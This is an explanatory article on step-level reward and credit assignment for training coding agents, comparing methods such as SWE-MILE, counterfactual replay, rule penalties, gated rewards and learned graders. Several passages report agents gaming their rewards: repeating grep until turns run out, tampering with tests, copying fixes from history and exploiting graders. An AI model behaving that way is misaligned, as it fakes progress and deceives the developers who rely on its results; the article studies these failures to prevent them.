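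Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

When attempts end, the guarantee also requires all of them to finish with the same potential, usually zero. The last shaping reward then takes back whatever potential the agent has accumulated. From any state s, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they cannot change which action is best. They can still speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback right after the step that made the difference.

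### Files found and tests repaired

*SWE-MILE* applies this idea to coding agents with two potentials, one for the files the agent has seen and one for the state of the tests.

The navigation potential is the average score of the relevant files, which are usually the ones that the developer's patch changes. A file scores 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The score never falls, so rereading a file earns nothing. A failed attempt to open a file also earns nothing, because the score depends on what the agent saw.

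The verification potential is

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b,$$

where p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if the agent has broken any test at all. Without it, breaking one test in 100 would lower the potential by only 0.005.

The total potential is 0.05 times the navigation potential plus 0.2 times the verification potential, and each step earns the change in that total. Suppose a bug has one relevant file, two failing tests and 100 passing tests, and the agent fixes it in four consecutive steps:

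| Step | Navigation potential | Verification potential | Reward for the step | Credit including later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.048 |
| The agent reads the file | 1 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.074 |
| An edit repairs one test and breaks three | 1 | 0.385 | +0.077 | +0.099 |
| Another edit repairs everything | 1 | 1 | +0.123 | +0.123 |

The third step would have earned 0.1 if it had broken nothing, so breaking three tests cost it only 0.023.

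The last column includes what *SWE-MILE* calls backward credit. A correct edit often depends on the search that found the code, so each step also receives a small share of later rewards. The credit for step t is

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u - 0.25\,m_t,$$

where r is the change in potential and m is 1 if the step contains an invalid tool call and 0 otherwise.

Training adds this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. *SWE-MILE* samples 16 attempts per task. If eight pass, each passing attempt gets about +0.53 and each failing one −0.53. A step with a credit of +0.1 then has an advantage of +0.63 in a passing attempt and −0.43 in a failing one. If only one of the 16 passes, each failing attempt gets −0.07, and the same step in a failing attempt has an advantage of +0.03. Useful steps in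 failed attempts therefore get a positive advantage only on tasks that the agent rarely solves. On other tasks, training still discourages these steps, but less than it would without the credit.

On tasks the agent never solves, the potentials have no effect, even though some attempts may get closer to a solution than others. Training discards any group in which all attempts pass or all fail and returns the task to the pool.

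Running the tests after every edit would slow training down if the agent had to wait for the results. *SWE-MILE* therefore gives each attempt a second copy of the repository, called a shadow sandbox. Whenever the agent changes the repository, the system repeats the change in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent continues working. In a training run with 9,600 attempts, the system ran the tests about four times per attempt, at 7.3 seconds each. This delayed the end of an average attempt by only 2.1 seconds, while the model spent more than five minutes generating text. The method relies on the same changes to the same starting code producing the same repository.

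### Does the 1999 guarantee still hold?

*SWE-MILE* is inspired by the 1999 result, but its credit does not meet the theorem's conditions. Backward credit counts later changes in potential at 18% or less, while the theorem would count them in full. The penalty for invalid tool calls isn't a change in potential. Most importantly, the last step doesn't subtract the accumulated potential, so an agent keeps the reward it earned for a partial repair.

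Backward credit mostly preserves the protection against repeatedly breaking and repairing tests. In the example, breaking one of the 100 passing tests after the final repair would give a reward of −0.021, and repairing it on the next step would give +0.021. Backward credit raises the reward for the breaking step only to −0.017, so the agent has no reason to break a test in order to repair it.

*SWE-MILE* also trains agents to write whole repositories from a specification, and it changes the formula for that task. The verification potential is the number of additional tests that pass, and the reward for a single step counts at most three tests gained or six lost. With these limits, gains and losses no longer cancel. An agent that breaks 12 tests in one step loses 0.6, then gains 1.2 if it repairs them three at a time. But the step that broke the tests still receives negative credit, because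 it gets only a small share of the later gains. Backward credit weakens the link between a step and later rewards, which gives up the 1999 guarantee but removes the incentive to break tests and then repair them.

Keeping the reward for partial repairs has a more serious effect. Suppose an agent has one edit left before it submits. A safe edit always repairs one of the two failing tests and never the other. A bold edit repairs both with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. Only the bold edit can ever pass, so an outcome reward favours it whenever q is above zero. With the verification weight w, the safe edit earns 0.5w, while the bold edit earns 1 + w when it succeeds. The bold edit has the higher expected advantage only if

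$$q > \frac{0.5\,w}{1+w}.$$

With *SWE-MILE*'s weight of 0.2, the threshold is 8.3%, so training would favour the safe edit, which never fixes the bug, over a bold one that works 5% of the time. With a weight of 1, the threshold would be 25%.

In *SWE-MILE*'s experiments, increasing either weight first improved performance on both benchmarks and then reduced it. The decline was steeper for the verification weight. *SWE-MILE* suggests that strong progress signals suppress exploration, and the example shows one way this could happen.

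### More solved tasks in fewer turns

The main experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,952 Python tasks. The results are averages over four attempts per task:

| Training | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Turns | Solved on SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| *SWE-MILE* | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |
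| Without either potential | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| Without the navigation potential | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
| Without the verification potential | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
| Without backward credit | 61.4% | 94.4 | 38.3% | 89.2 |

The version without either potential is the best comparison because it uses the same outcome advantage and penalty for invalid calls. Adding both potentials raised the results by 4.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Most of the gain came from the tests, as the navigation potential alone raised the results by about one point.

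*SWE-MILE* does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. It also reports the results from each method's best checkpoint, which probably makes all of them slightly too high.

The agent trained with the potentials also needed about a third fewer turns than the one trained with GRPO. Part of this reduction may come from a separate rule for attempts that run out of turns or context but still pass the tests. *SWE-MILE* scales their reward by how late the agent completed the fix, so an agent that fixes everything by turn 50 but keeps going until turn 200 receives 0.25. The version without either potential gave all such attempts 0.6, which gave the agent less incentive to stop.

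On whole repositories, a larger model trained with *SWE-MILE* scored 54.7 on one benchmark and 33.1 on another, compared with 51.3 and 28.0 after GRPO. It also used about a quarter fewer turns. Collecting the measurements was harder there because one test run took about five minutes. The system used four shadow sandboxes per attempt and tested some consecutive edits together.

The method depends on information that only the training system has. It identifies relevant files from the developer's patch or a similar list, so an agent that fixes the bug in a different file misses up to 0.05 of the reward. It also needs a program for each programming language to read individual test results. It counts all fail-to-pass tests equally, although one may check the main behaviour and another a minor detail.

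### Comparing steps taken from the same state

Another way to judge a step is to compare attempts that reached the same state and then acted differently. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GiGPO, which collects all the actions that a group of attempts took from an identical state and compares the rewards that followed. Each action's advantage is the attempt's usual GRPO advantage plus the result of this comparison.

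One of the paper's examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online store. In one attempt, an agent on a page of search results opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, the agent clicks through to the next page from the same page of results and never finds the item. If a purchase earns 1 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, opening the right item is worth 0.9, opening the wrong one 0.73 and going to the next page 0. GRPO would give both item clicks the same advantage.

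In GiGPO, the credit for a good step still depends on how its own attempt ended. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He et al., 2026) removes this limitation with GraphGPO, which merges all the attempts into one graph of states and actions. For each state, GraphGPO finds the shortest route to success, which can combine steps from different attempts. An action gets more credit the closer it brings the agent to success. If a failed attempt quickly reached a state from which another attempt went on to succeed, the failed attempt's early steps get credit.

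Cheng and colleagues measured how often steps made progress in failed and successful attempts at ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Early in training, 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65.3% of the steps in successful attempts did not. A 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate in ALFWorld of 83.3% after training with GRPO, 94.3% with GiGPO and 95.3% with GraphGPO.

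Identical states are common in such environments. Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of states in ALFWorld occurred more than once in a group of attempts. But two coding agents rarely have exactly the same repository and history. When no states match, GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO.

*SWE-MILE* tested both methods on coding tasks, defining a state by the number of fail-to-pass tests that pass, the number of pass-to-pass tests that pass, which relevant files the agent has found, and which of them it has read. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with GRPO solved 58.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.4% for GiGPO and 59.9% for GraphGPO. The GiGPO and GraphGPO models both used about 20 fewer turns than the GRPO model. The gains in tasks solved were small, but matching states might work better for code with a better definition of a state.

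Any simple definition of when two repositories are in the same state will group together some very different ones. Suppose one agent makes the first of two failing tests pass with a sound change, and another does it with a special case that it will have to remove later. A definition based on test counts would treat the two repositories as the same. If the first agent goes on to succeed, GraphGPO will then also credit the special case with bringing the second agent close to success.

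### Going back and trying a different action

A training system does not have to wait for two attempts to reach the same state by chance. It can restore a state and try something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this at up to four steps of each attempt. The system restores the repository and the conversation to the moment before the step, has the agent choose a different action, and lets it continue until it submits or reaches the limit of 50 turns. The advantage of the original step is the difference in final reward,

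$$\hat{A}_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde{\tau}_t),$$

where τ is the original attempt and the tilde marks the one with the different action. With a 0-or-1 reward, there are only three possible values:

| Original attempt | Attempt with a different action | Advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | +1 | The agent reads the test file and finds the number it has to change. When it reads the documentation instead, it never finds it. |
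| Passes | Passes | 0 | Either action leads to a working patch. |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | Neither action saves the attempt. |
| Fails | Passes | −1 | The agent's edit contains a typo in an error message. A slightly different edit has the right message. |

The +1 and −1 examples come from Li and colleagues' training run. Steps that the system does not replay keep the usual outcome advantage.

In a failed attempt, even a good replayed step can't earn positive credit. At best, it gets 0 instead of the negative advantage that the whole attempt would otherwise receive. A step in a passing attempt also gets 0 if the agent would have passed without it.

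A single comparison is noisy, because the agent makes new random choices after the restored step. Suppose the action the agent took leads to a pass 80% of the time and the alternative 50% of the time. The comparison gives +1 in 40% of cases, 0 in 50%, and −1, which penalizes the better action, in 10%. Only the average over many comparisons, +0.3, reflects the true difference in pass rates.

This average has a simple relation to the standard advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of passing after action a in state s, V(s) the chance of passing before the agent chooses, and π(a | s) the probability that it chooses a. If the alternative comes from the same policy with only the original action excluded, then

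$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t\big] = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{1 - \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The comparison therefore has the right sign on average, but it exaggerates the value of actions that the agent already prefers. If the agent chooses the better action 80% of the time in the example, V is 0.74. The better action's standard advantage is then 0.06, but the comparison gives 0.3, five times as much. The relation is only approximate for Li and colleagues' method because it samples alternatives slightly more randomly than the original actions.

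The system chooses which steps to replay by how uncertain the agent was about its action, with extra weight for file edits and shell commands. It skips steps where the agent was nearly certain. In logged attempts, 41% of the chosen steps were the agent's first contact with a file that the developer's patch changes, compared with 13% of randomly chosen steps. Li and colleagues note that choosing steps after seeing the whole attempt changes the training objective, rather than just estimating the usual one more precisely.

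### Are the replays worth their cost?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a weaker model than the one used in *SWE-MILE*, on 3,472 tasks. After training with replays on 24,000 attempts, the model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% after GRPO. But the replays increased training time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. When GRPO ran for the same 40 hours on the same eight GPUs, it completed 37,824 attempts and reached 36.7%. The five-point lead at equal elapsed time, averaged over three training runs, is good evidence that the replays were a better use of the hardware than additional ordinary attempts.

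Replays might help simply because they find more patches that pass. To test this, Li and colleagues tried a version that used replays only to select better attempts. If the original attempt failed and a replay passed, the replay replaced it in ordinary GRPO training. Each method had 48 GPU-hours and three runs. GRPO reached 33.3%, selecting better attempts reached 34.4%, and using the difference as credit reached 36.2%. Extra successes therefore explain at most part of the gain.

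Restoring a state has to be fast. In single runs with the same budget of 48 GPU-hours, Li and colleagues artificially made restoring and replaying take longer. The model solved 36.2% of the tasks at the normal duration, 34.8% at twice that duration, and 33.2% at four times, slightly below GRPO's 33.4%. The gain over GRPO therefore disappeared somewhere between two and four times the normal duration. Projects with slow builds or databases that take a long time to restore could easily exceed that.

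Replays also need a stable environment, or the difference in reward may come from an unreliable test. Li and colleagues removed every task whose reference patch did not give the same test results in three runs, which was 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. They also fixed the versions of all downloaded packages and recorded the network responses that tests relied on. When they changed the output of 10% of the replayed steps, the result fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above GRPO.

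### Is outcome feedback fundamentally harder to learn from?

These gains might suggest that an agent needs feedback on individual steps to learn long tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that it does not. They consider a fixed collection of n attempts, each with only its total reward. From these, a learner can fit a reward function for single steps whose sum over each attempt matches the known total, and then use it as a process reward. Their main theorem limits how far the estimated value of a new policy π can be from its true value J(π):

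$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here H is the number of steps, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C(π) measures how well the collection covers the new policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the old policy did.

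Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough in this formula. Theorists had expected the formula to require the corresponding ratio for whole attempts, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Learning from step rewards depends on the same single-step ratio, so outcome feedback needs more data by a factor that grows only as a power of the number of steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process feedback works better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms.

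This is less reassuring for coding agents because an agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far, so two attempts that differ at the start never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's state contains its whole text, the ratio for single steps becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts. Suppose a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 80 steps in a good attempt. The ratio would be 1.1 if each state were independent of the earlier choices, but for the whole attempt it is 1.1 to the power of 80, or about 2,000.

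To keep the bound the same as attempts get longer, n must grow with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 80 would take 512 times as many attempts. This is an upper limit, and an agent may need far fewer in practice. But even a polynomial increase in attempts can be too large when each one takes fifteen minutes.

The theorem also doesn't contradict the experiments. GRPO doesn't estimate which steps earned the reward, so we can infer little from its results about what a better algorithm could learn from the same outcomes. Li and colleagues' method uses only final test results as feedback and learned more than GRPO in the same time, which fits the view that the algorithm was the bottleneck. *SWE-MILE* gets additional information by running the tests on unfinished work.

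Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage function of any policy is safe to use as a process reward, meaning that an agent trained to maximise it learns the same best policy as one trained on outcomes. In a repeatable environment, this follows from the 1999 result. The advantage of a step is its own reward plus the change in the chance of passing, so it is a shaping reward with that chance as the potential.

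Rewarding an agent at each step for its chance of passing can provably fail. An agent that earned 0.9 for every step it took with a 90% chance of passing could collect more reward by delaying submission. *SWE-MILE*'s verification potential is in effect a rough estimate of the chance of passing, and rewarding changes in it avoids this problem.

### Credit for satisfying faulty tests

*SWE-MILE* and Li and colleagues' method both measure progress towards passing the tests, so errors in the tests lead to errors in the rewards. In *SWE-MILE*, the edit that produces the faulty one-cent patch for the invoice bug raises the verification potential from 0 to 1 and earns the full +0.2. In Li and colleagues' method, the same edit gets +1 if the agent fails after trying something else.

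Overly strict tests cause the opposite error. In the pandas task, a hidden test requires the developer's exact warning, so an edit that adds an equally clear warning in other words would earn nothing for that test in *SWE-MILE*. Li and colleagues' method would give the same edit −1 if the original attempt failed and the alternative happened to produce the required warning.

Replaying steps can also reinforce a shortcut more strongly. In the earlier example, 90% of attempts were honest and passed half the time, while 10% used a shortcut that passed 95% of the time. If these were the only two options at a single step, subtracting the group's average reward would give the shortcut an average advantage of +0.41 and the honest action −0.05. Comparing each action with the other instead gives +0.45 and −0.45. Weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, the push towards the shortcut is twice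 as strong as it is with the group average.

The same problem arises when an agent copies the fix from the repository's history. If the agent passes after reading the history and fails without reading it, the replay correctly identifies the command that made the difference and gives it a reward of +1.

*SWE-MILE* blocks some of these shortcuts by rejecting and reversing any change to the protected test files and penalising the agent for trying. Li and colleagues found that replays alone did not solve the problem. In a breakdown of failures on SWE-bench Verified, the agent had tampered with the tests or their setup in 6.6% of cases after training with replays and 6.7% after GRPO. They recommend stronger tests and a separate check that doesn't depend on running them.

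Even with better tests, neither method would detect that one agent had misdiagnosed the invoice bug. *SWE-MILE* would credit that agent's search and edit just as it would the careful agent's, and a replay would reward the edit whenever the alternative failed.

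## Can rules or another model grade how the agent worked?

A small coding agent trained with fixed rules learned to test its edits and stop repeating errors on tasks it had been unable to solve, but it still solved none of them. Adding scores from language-model graders to the reinforcement-learning reward has raised the share of solved tasks by 2 to 3 percentage points. The largest gains came when developers used a grader to choose examples for the agent to imitate, or to advise the agent while it worked.

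### Penalties for faults a program can check

A program can easily detect some bad actions, such as repeating a command that has just failed, but it can rarely determine whether an agent is making progress. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) therefore keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty on its own tokens, and one that meets an outstanding requirement, such as testing a recent edit, gets a credit.

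The rules matter most when every attempt in a group fails. In simplified form, the reward of an attempt is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the sum of the attempt's penalties and credits, and β is a weight. Its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts in the same group. If all attempts fail, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and the agent can learn only from Φ. An attempt in which the agent tested its edit then gets a higher reward than one in which it didn't, although neither fixed the bug.

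Li and Shi tried such rules on SWE-smith tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of them. The agent earned reward for running tests and making edits, and lost reward for rerunning a failed command or leaving an edit untested. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the rules, this rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in the other, and test runs per attempt rose to 7.6 and 12.9. Repeated errors and untested edits became rare.

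Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits directly rewarded some of this improvement. They treat the fall in repeated errors and untested edits as independent evidence, but the penalties targeted those faults. Thirteen test runs in an attempt that fixes nothing could be diligence or a way to collect credit. The experiment therefore shows that rules can change an agent's conduct when the outcome reward can't, but not that the new conduct helps to fix bugs.

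A reward for progress would not have helped such a weak agent. In a separate check on SWE-bench tasks with more than one failing test, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never made a failing test pass, so a reward based on the share of those tests that passed would have been zero every time. The progress rewards in *SWE-MILE* worked with a model that already solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified.

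Li and Shi penalised destructive actions, such as deleting whole directories, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 after outcome-only training. It solved 9.7% of the tasks and the outcome-only model solved 12.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalised model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive.

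An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, and Li and Shi found that it will learn to do so if it has no other reward. They trained a model to prove theorems with only a penalty for each failed proof step, and its success rate collapsed to almost zero in all three runs. They recommend that developers:

- penalise specific actions and never a lack of progress
- keep the outcome reward as the reason to finish the task
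- pair each penalty with a credit for the right behaviour
- show the agent a few examples of that behaviour if it never tries it by itself

On the invoice bug, such rules would catch the thrashing agent's repeated commands and untested patch, but not the misdiagnosis.

### An agent that searched until its turns ran out

Rewarding good steps can go wrong even if a program checks each step. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to repair repositories in at most 15 turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed, 0 for one that failed, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for no submission. Each step could also earn 0.1 for the correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

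If these rewards add up, an agent that runs a valid search command on all 15 turns earns 6.0 for its steps and loses 2 for not submitting, for a total of 4.0. An agent that submits a failing patch on turn 6 earns only 2.4. Searching for all 15 turns earns more than submitting a failing patch any time before turn 10. When reinforcement learning began, the model solved only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so it could hardly ever earn the 10 points for a working patch.

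With the rewards added together, the agent learned to repeat `grep`, a text-search command, until it ran out of turns. Over 100 training steps, the share of attempts in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, while its total reward kept rising.

Sun and colleagues prevented this with gated reward accumulation, which counts step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. They say the agent must submit a non-empty patch to reach it, but their formula, taken literally, would also withhold step rewards if the patch fails the tests. With the gate, the agent submitted something in 93.8% of attempts after 75 training steps.

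That figure overstates the improvement. The agent changed the repository in only 22.4% of attempts, compared with 19.6% before training, so about three-quarters of its submissions were empty. It mainly learned to submit an empty patch, which scored −1, instead of no patch, which scored −2. It still solved 0.2% of the tasks. The gate stopped the collapse, but the experiment can't show whether gated step rewards help an agent fix bugs.

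An intermediate threshold worked best. With no threshold, the agent eventually stopped submitting. When its steps earned a reward only if it solved the task, it learned more slowly than when it only had to submit. *OpenReward* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that use tools to judge long answers. They searched too much when tool use always earned a reward, and too little when only the final judgment did.

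A strict gate also removes the main advantage of Li and Shi's rules. If step rewards require a passing patch, the agent again learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

### The case for and against learned graders

Rules cover only faults that someone can define in advance. A learned grader can assess whether a search was sensible or an edit was premature, but it can be wrong.

The idea became prominent through mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. When they used it to pick one of many solutions to each problem, the chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. They used the process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train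 the model that wrote them.

In January 2025, DeepSeek explained why it had given up on process reward models when developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with outcome rewards. It found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct, because models judged steps poorly and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. It also argued that a policy inevitably learns to exploit a learned grader, and that retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates training. It still considered such graders useful for ranking answers.

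Four systems from 2026 apply learned graders to coding agents. Only *SWE-TRACE* uses the grader's score as part of a reinforcement-learning reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) use the score to build examples for imitation, and *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) uses it to pick actions at run time.

| System | What it scores | Basis for the scores | What the score does |
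|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-TRACE* | A finished attempt | Test results and another model's preferences | Forms part of the reward |
| Huang and colleagues | Possible next actions, or short stretches of an attempt | Four written criteria and the reference patch | Selects steps for training examples |
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | Stretches of ten steps | Facts that an agent needs in order to reach the reference patch | Selects steps for training examples |
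| Dihan | Possible next actions | Simple signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file | Selects actions at run time |

### A conduct score inside the reward

*SWE-TRACE* first writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each task. The criteria name the files and functions the agent should find, the kind of edit it should make and a reasonable number of steps. They also discourage needless repeated checks. The language model MiniMax 2.5 wrote the first rubrics, and the developers used them to train a smaller model to generate rubrics.

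The grader learned from pairs of attempts. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one of them. Training pushed the grader to give the better attempt a higher score. The finished grader reads a whole attempt and returns a single score s between 0 and 1, which enters the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail,}\\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass,}\end{cases} \qquad \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1.$$

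Because γ is above one half, every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failing one. The grader can rank a careful attempt above a careless one, but it scores each attempt as a whole, so it doesn't identify which steps were careless.

How much the score matters depends on the group. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the grader gives the eight attempts at the invoice bug the following invented scores.

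| Attempt | Score | Reward | Advantage among all eight | Advantage if the group had only the four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.98 | +1.08 | +0.70 |
| One-cent patch | 0.8 | 0.96 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Thrashing | 0.3 | 0.86 | +0.80 | −1.71 |
| Misdiagnosis | 0.9 | 0.98 | +1.08 | +0.70 |
| Each of the four failures | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.00 | |

In the mixed group, training still reinforces the thrashing attempt, but slightly less than the other passing attempts. When every attempt in a group passes, the grader alone determines the advantages, and training strongly discourages thrashing. This can correct bad habits on easy tasks, where the outcome reward provides no training signal.

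The same holds when every attempt fails, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences in score. The margin between passes and failures therefore doesn't limit the grader's influence in uniform groups, and the grader's mistakes there would count in full. About half of the groups in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run were uniform.

*SWE-TRACE* compared this reward with a test-only reward, starting both from the same model:

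| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Test-only reward | Reward with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Adding the grader to test-only training raised the two models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points, and the agents wrote about 10% fewer tokens per task. Test-only training had made the smaller model worse, so with the grader it scored only 1.1 points higher than it had before any reinforcement learning.

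Two other groups reimplemented the method in *SWE-MILE* and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* to compare it with their own. It gained 2.3 to 2.7 points over GRPO, so the improvement in solved tasks seems real. But agents trained with it took slightly more turns than with GRPO, which casts doubt on whether it saves effort. The groups' own methods, which base rewards on running the code, gained about twice as much, although each group had more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's.

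### A rubric applied to the thrashing attempt

Huang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, wrote one rubric for all tasks. A language model gives each possible next action 0 to 4 points on four criteria of equal weight:

- Workflow: does the action follow a sensible order, from running the existing tests and reproducing the bug to editing and checking?
- Information: will it reveal something useful or move the fix forward?
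- Strategy: does it build on what the agent has already learned?
- Errors: does it avoid mistakes, repetition and irrelevant work?

The grader also sees the reference patch. Applied to the thrashing attempt at the invoice bug, the rubric might give these scores, again invented:

| Action | Workflow | Information | Strategy | Errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the invoice page before reading any code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
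| Undoes the edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Runs the same command for the sixth time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries another rounding function | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Spreads the spare cents over the first shares | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Submits without testing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

Such scores identify the one useful step. The grader can recognise it before anyone runs a test because it resembles the reference patch.

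In Huang and colleagues' method, the agent would probably never reach most of these steps. It proposes three or five actions at each turn, and only the highest-scoring one runs. If one of the first turn's proposals were to run the existing tests, it would easily outscore the blind edit. In another version, the grader compares sequences of five or seven steps together with their results. In both versions, an attempt becomes a training example only if its final patch passes, and the model then learns to imitate 500 such examples.

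The 36-billion-parameter model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training it to imitate attempts selected only by tests raised the figure to 36.6%. With the grader, the model reached 39.3% for three proposals per turn and 42.6% for five. The versions that compared stretches reached 40.2% and 40.5%.

The agent's conduct also improved. With five proposals, it ran tests in 87.8% of attempts, compared with 81.7% under selection by tests alone, and its average number of turns fell from 35.2 to 32.0. Huang and colleagues noticed that the grader favoured reading 400 lines of a file over 200, and a combined command over a single one. An agent that learns these preferences takes fewer turns without necessarily doing less work, which may explain part of the drop.

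The grader helped even an agent that was better than it at fixing bugs. The grader solved 43% of the benchmark itself, and with its help a stronger version of the agent improved from 48.0% to 50.6%. Selection by tests alone left that agent at 46.8%. The reference patch probably makes this possible, since recognising a step towards a known answer is easier than finding the answer.

The misdiagnosis would score well on this rubric, especially because its edit matches the reference. A grader that detected the false explanation could lower its strategy score, but even a 0 there would lower the average by only one point out of four.

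### Working backwards from the developer's patch

*From Patches to Trajectories* uses the reference patch to work out what an agent has to learn before it can write the fix. One language model lists milestones, such as reproducing the bug, explaining its cause and planning the fix, along with facts about the repository. Another removes any item that reveals the answer. The remaining items, a median of 18, form a graph in which each item becomes available once the agent has established the items it depends on.

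Each step of an attempt then gets a progress score:

$$\mathrm{Prog}_t = \frac{\text{items newly established at step } t}{\text{items available before step } t}.$$

The score drops to zero if the step establishes an item that was not yet available, such as a fix planned before the agent has explained the bug. An item counts as established only if there is both a suitable action and an observation from which it follows.

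One training task involved a bug in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function ignored the user's filter and returned every security rule. The developer fixed this by changing one line, replacing a call that never finds the filter with the helper that the neighbouring functions use. The teacher, a large model that had not seen the fix, was about to change a different layer of the program, where its patch would break an existing test.

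At that point, four facts were available. The system had the teacher write two possible continuations of ten steps, and a language model changed one step in each to steer it towards a missing fact:

| Continuation | Progress | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's first | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| Teacher's second | 0.58 | 8,700 |
| Second, with one step changed | 0.70 | 5,400 |
| First, with one step changed | 0.70 | Shorter than 5,400 |

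The changed step made the agent read a neighbouring function that handles filters correctly. That established one of the four available facts and earned 0.25, and later steps earned the rest. The system keeps the shortest continuation that makes progress of at least about 0.5, so it chose the last one. It adds only the first half of that continuation to the attempt, then repeats the process. If the final patch fails the tests, it discards the whole attempt.

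A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the resulting attempts solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% for one trained to imitate ordinary passing attempts by the same teacher. Most of this gain came from having more examples. For 70% of the training tasks, the teacher never succeeded on its own, but steering it produced passing attempts at many of them. With equal numbers of examples, the model trained on steered attempts solved 42.4%. Across two student models and two teachers, the gain with equal numbers of examples was between 0.8 and 2.8 points.

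The project also tested the effect of training on examples with unsupported conclusions. Normally, a changed step may mention only files and names that have already appeared, and a language model checks that the step's claims follow from earlier observations. Without these checks, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 43.2% of the tasks instead of 50.4%, and a smaller model's score fell by 8.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that imitating unsupported conclusions harms a coding agent's performance, even when every example ends in a passing patch.

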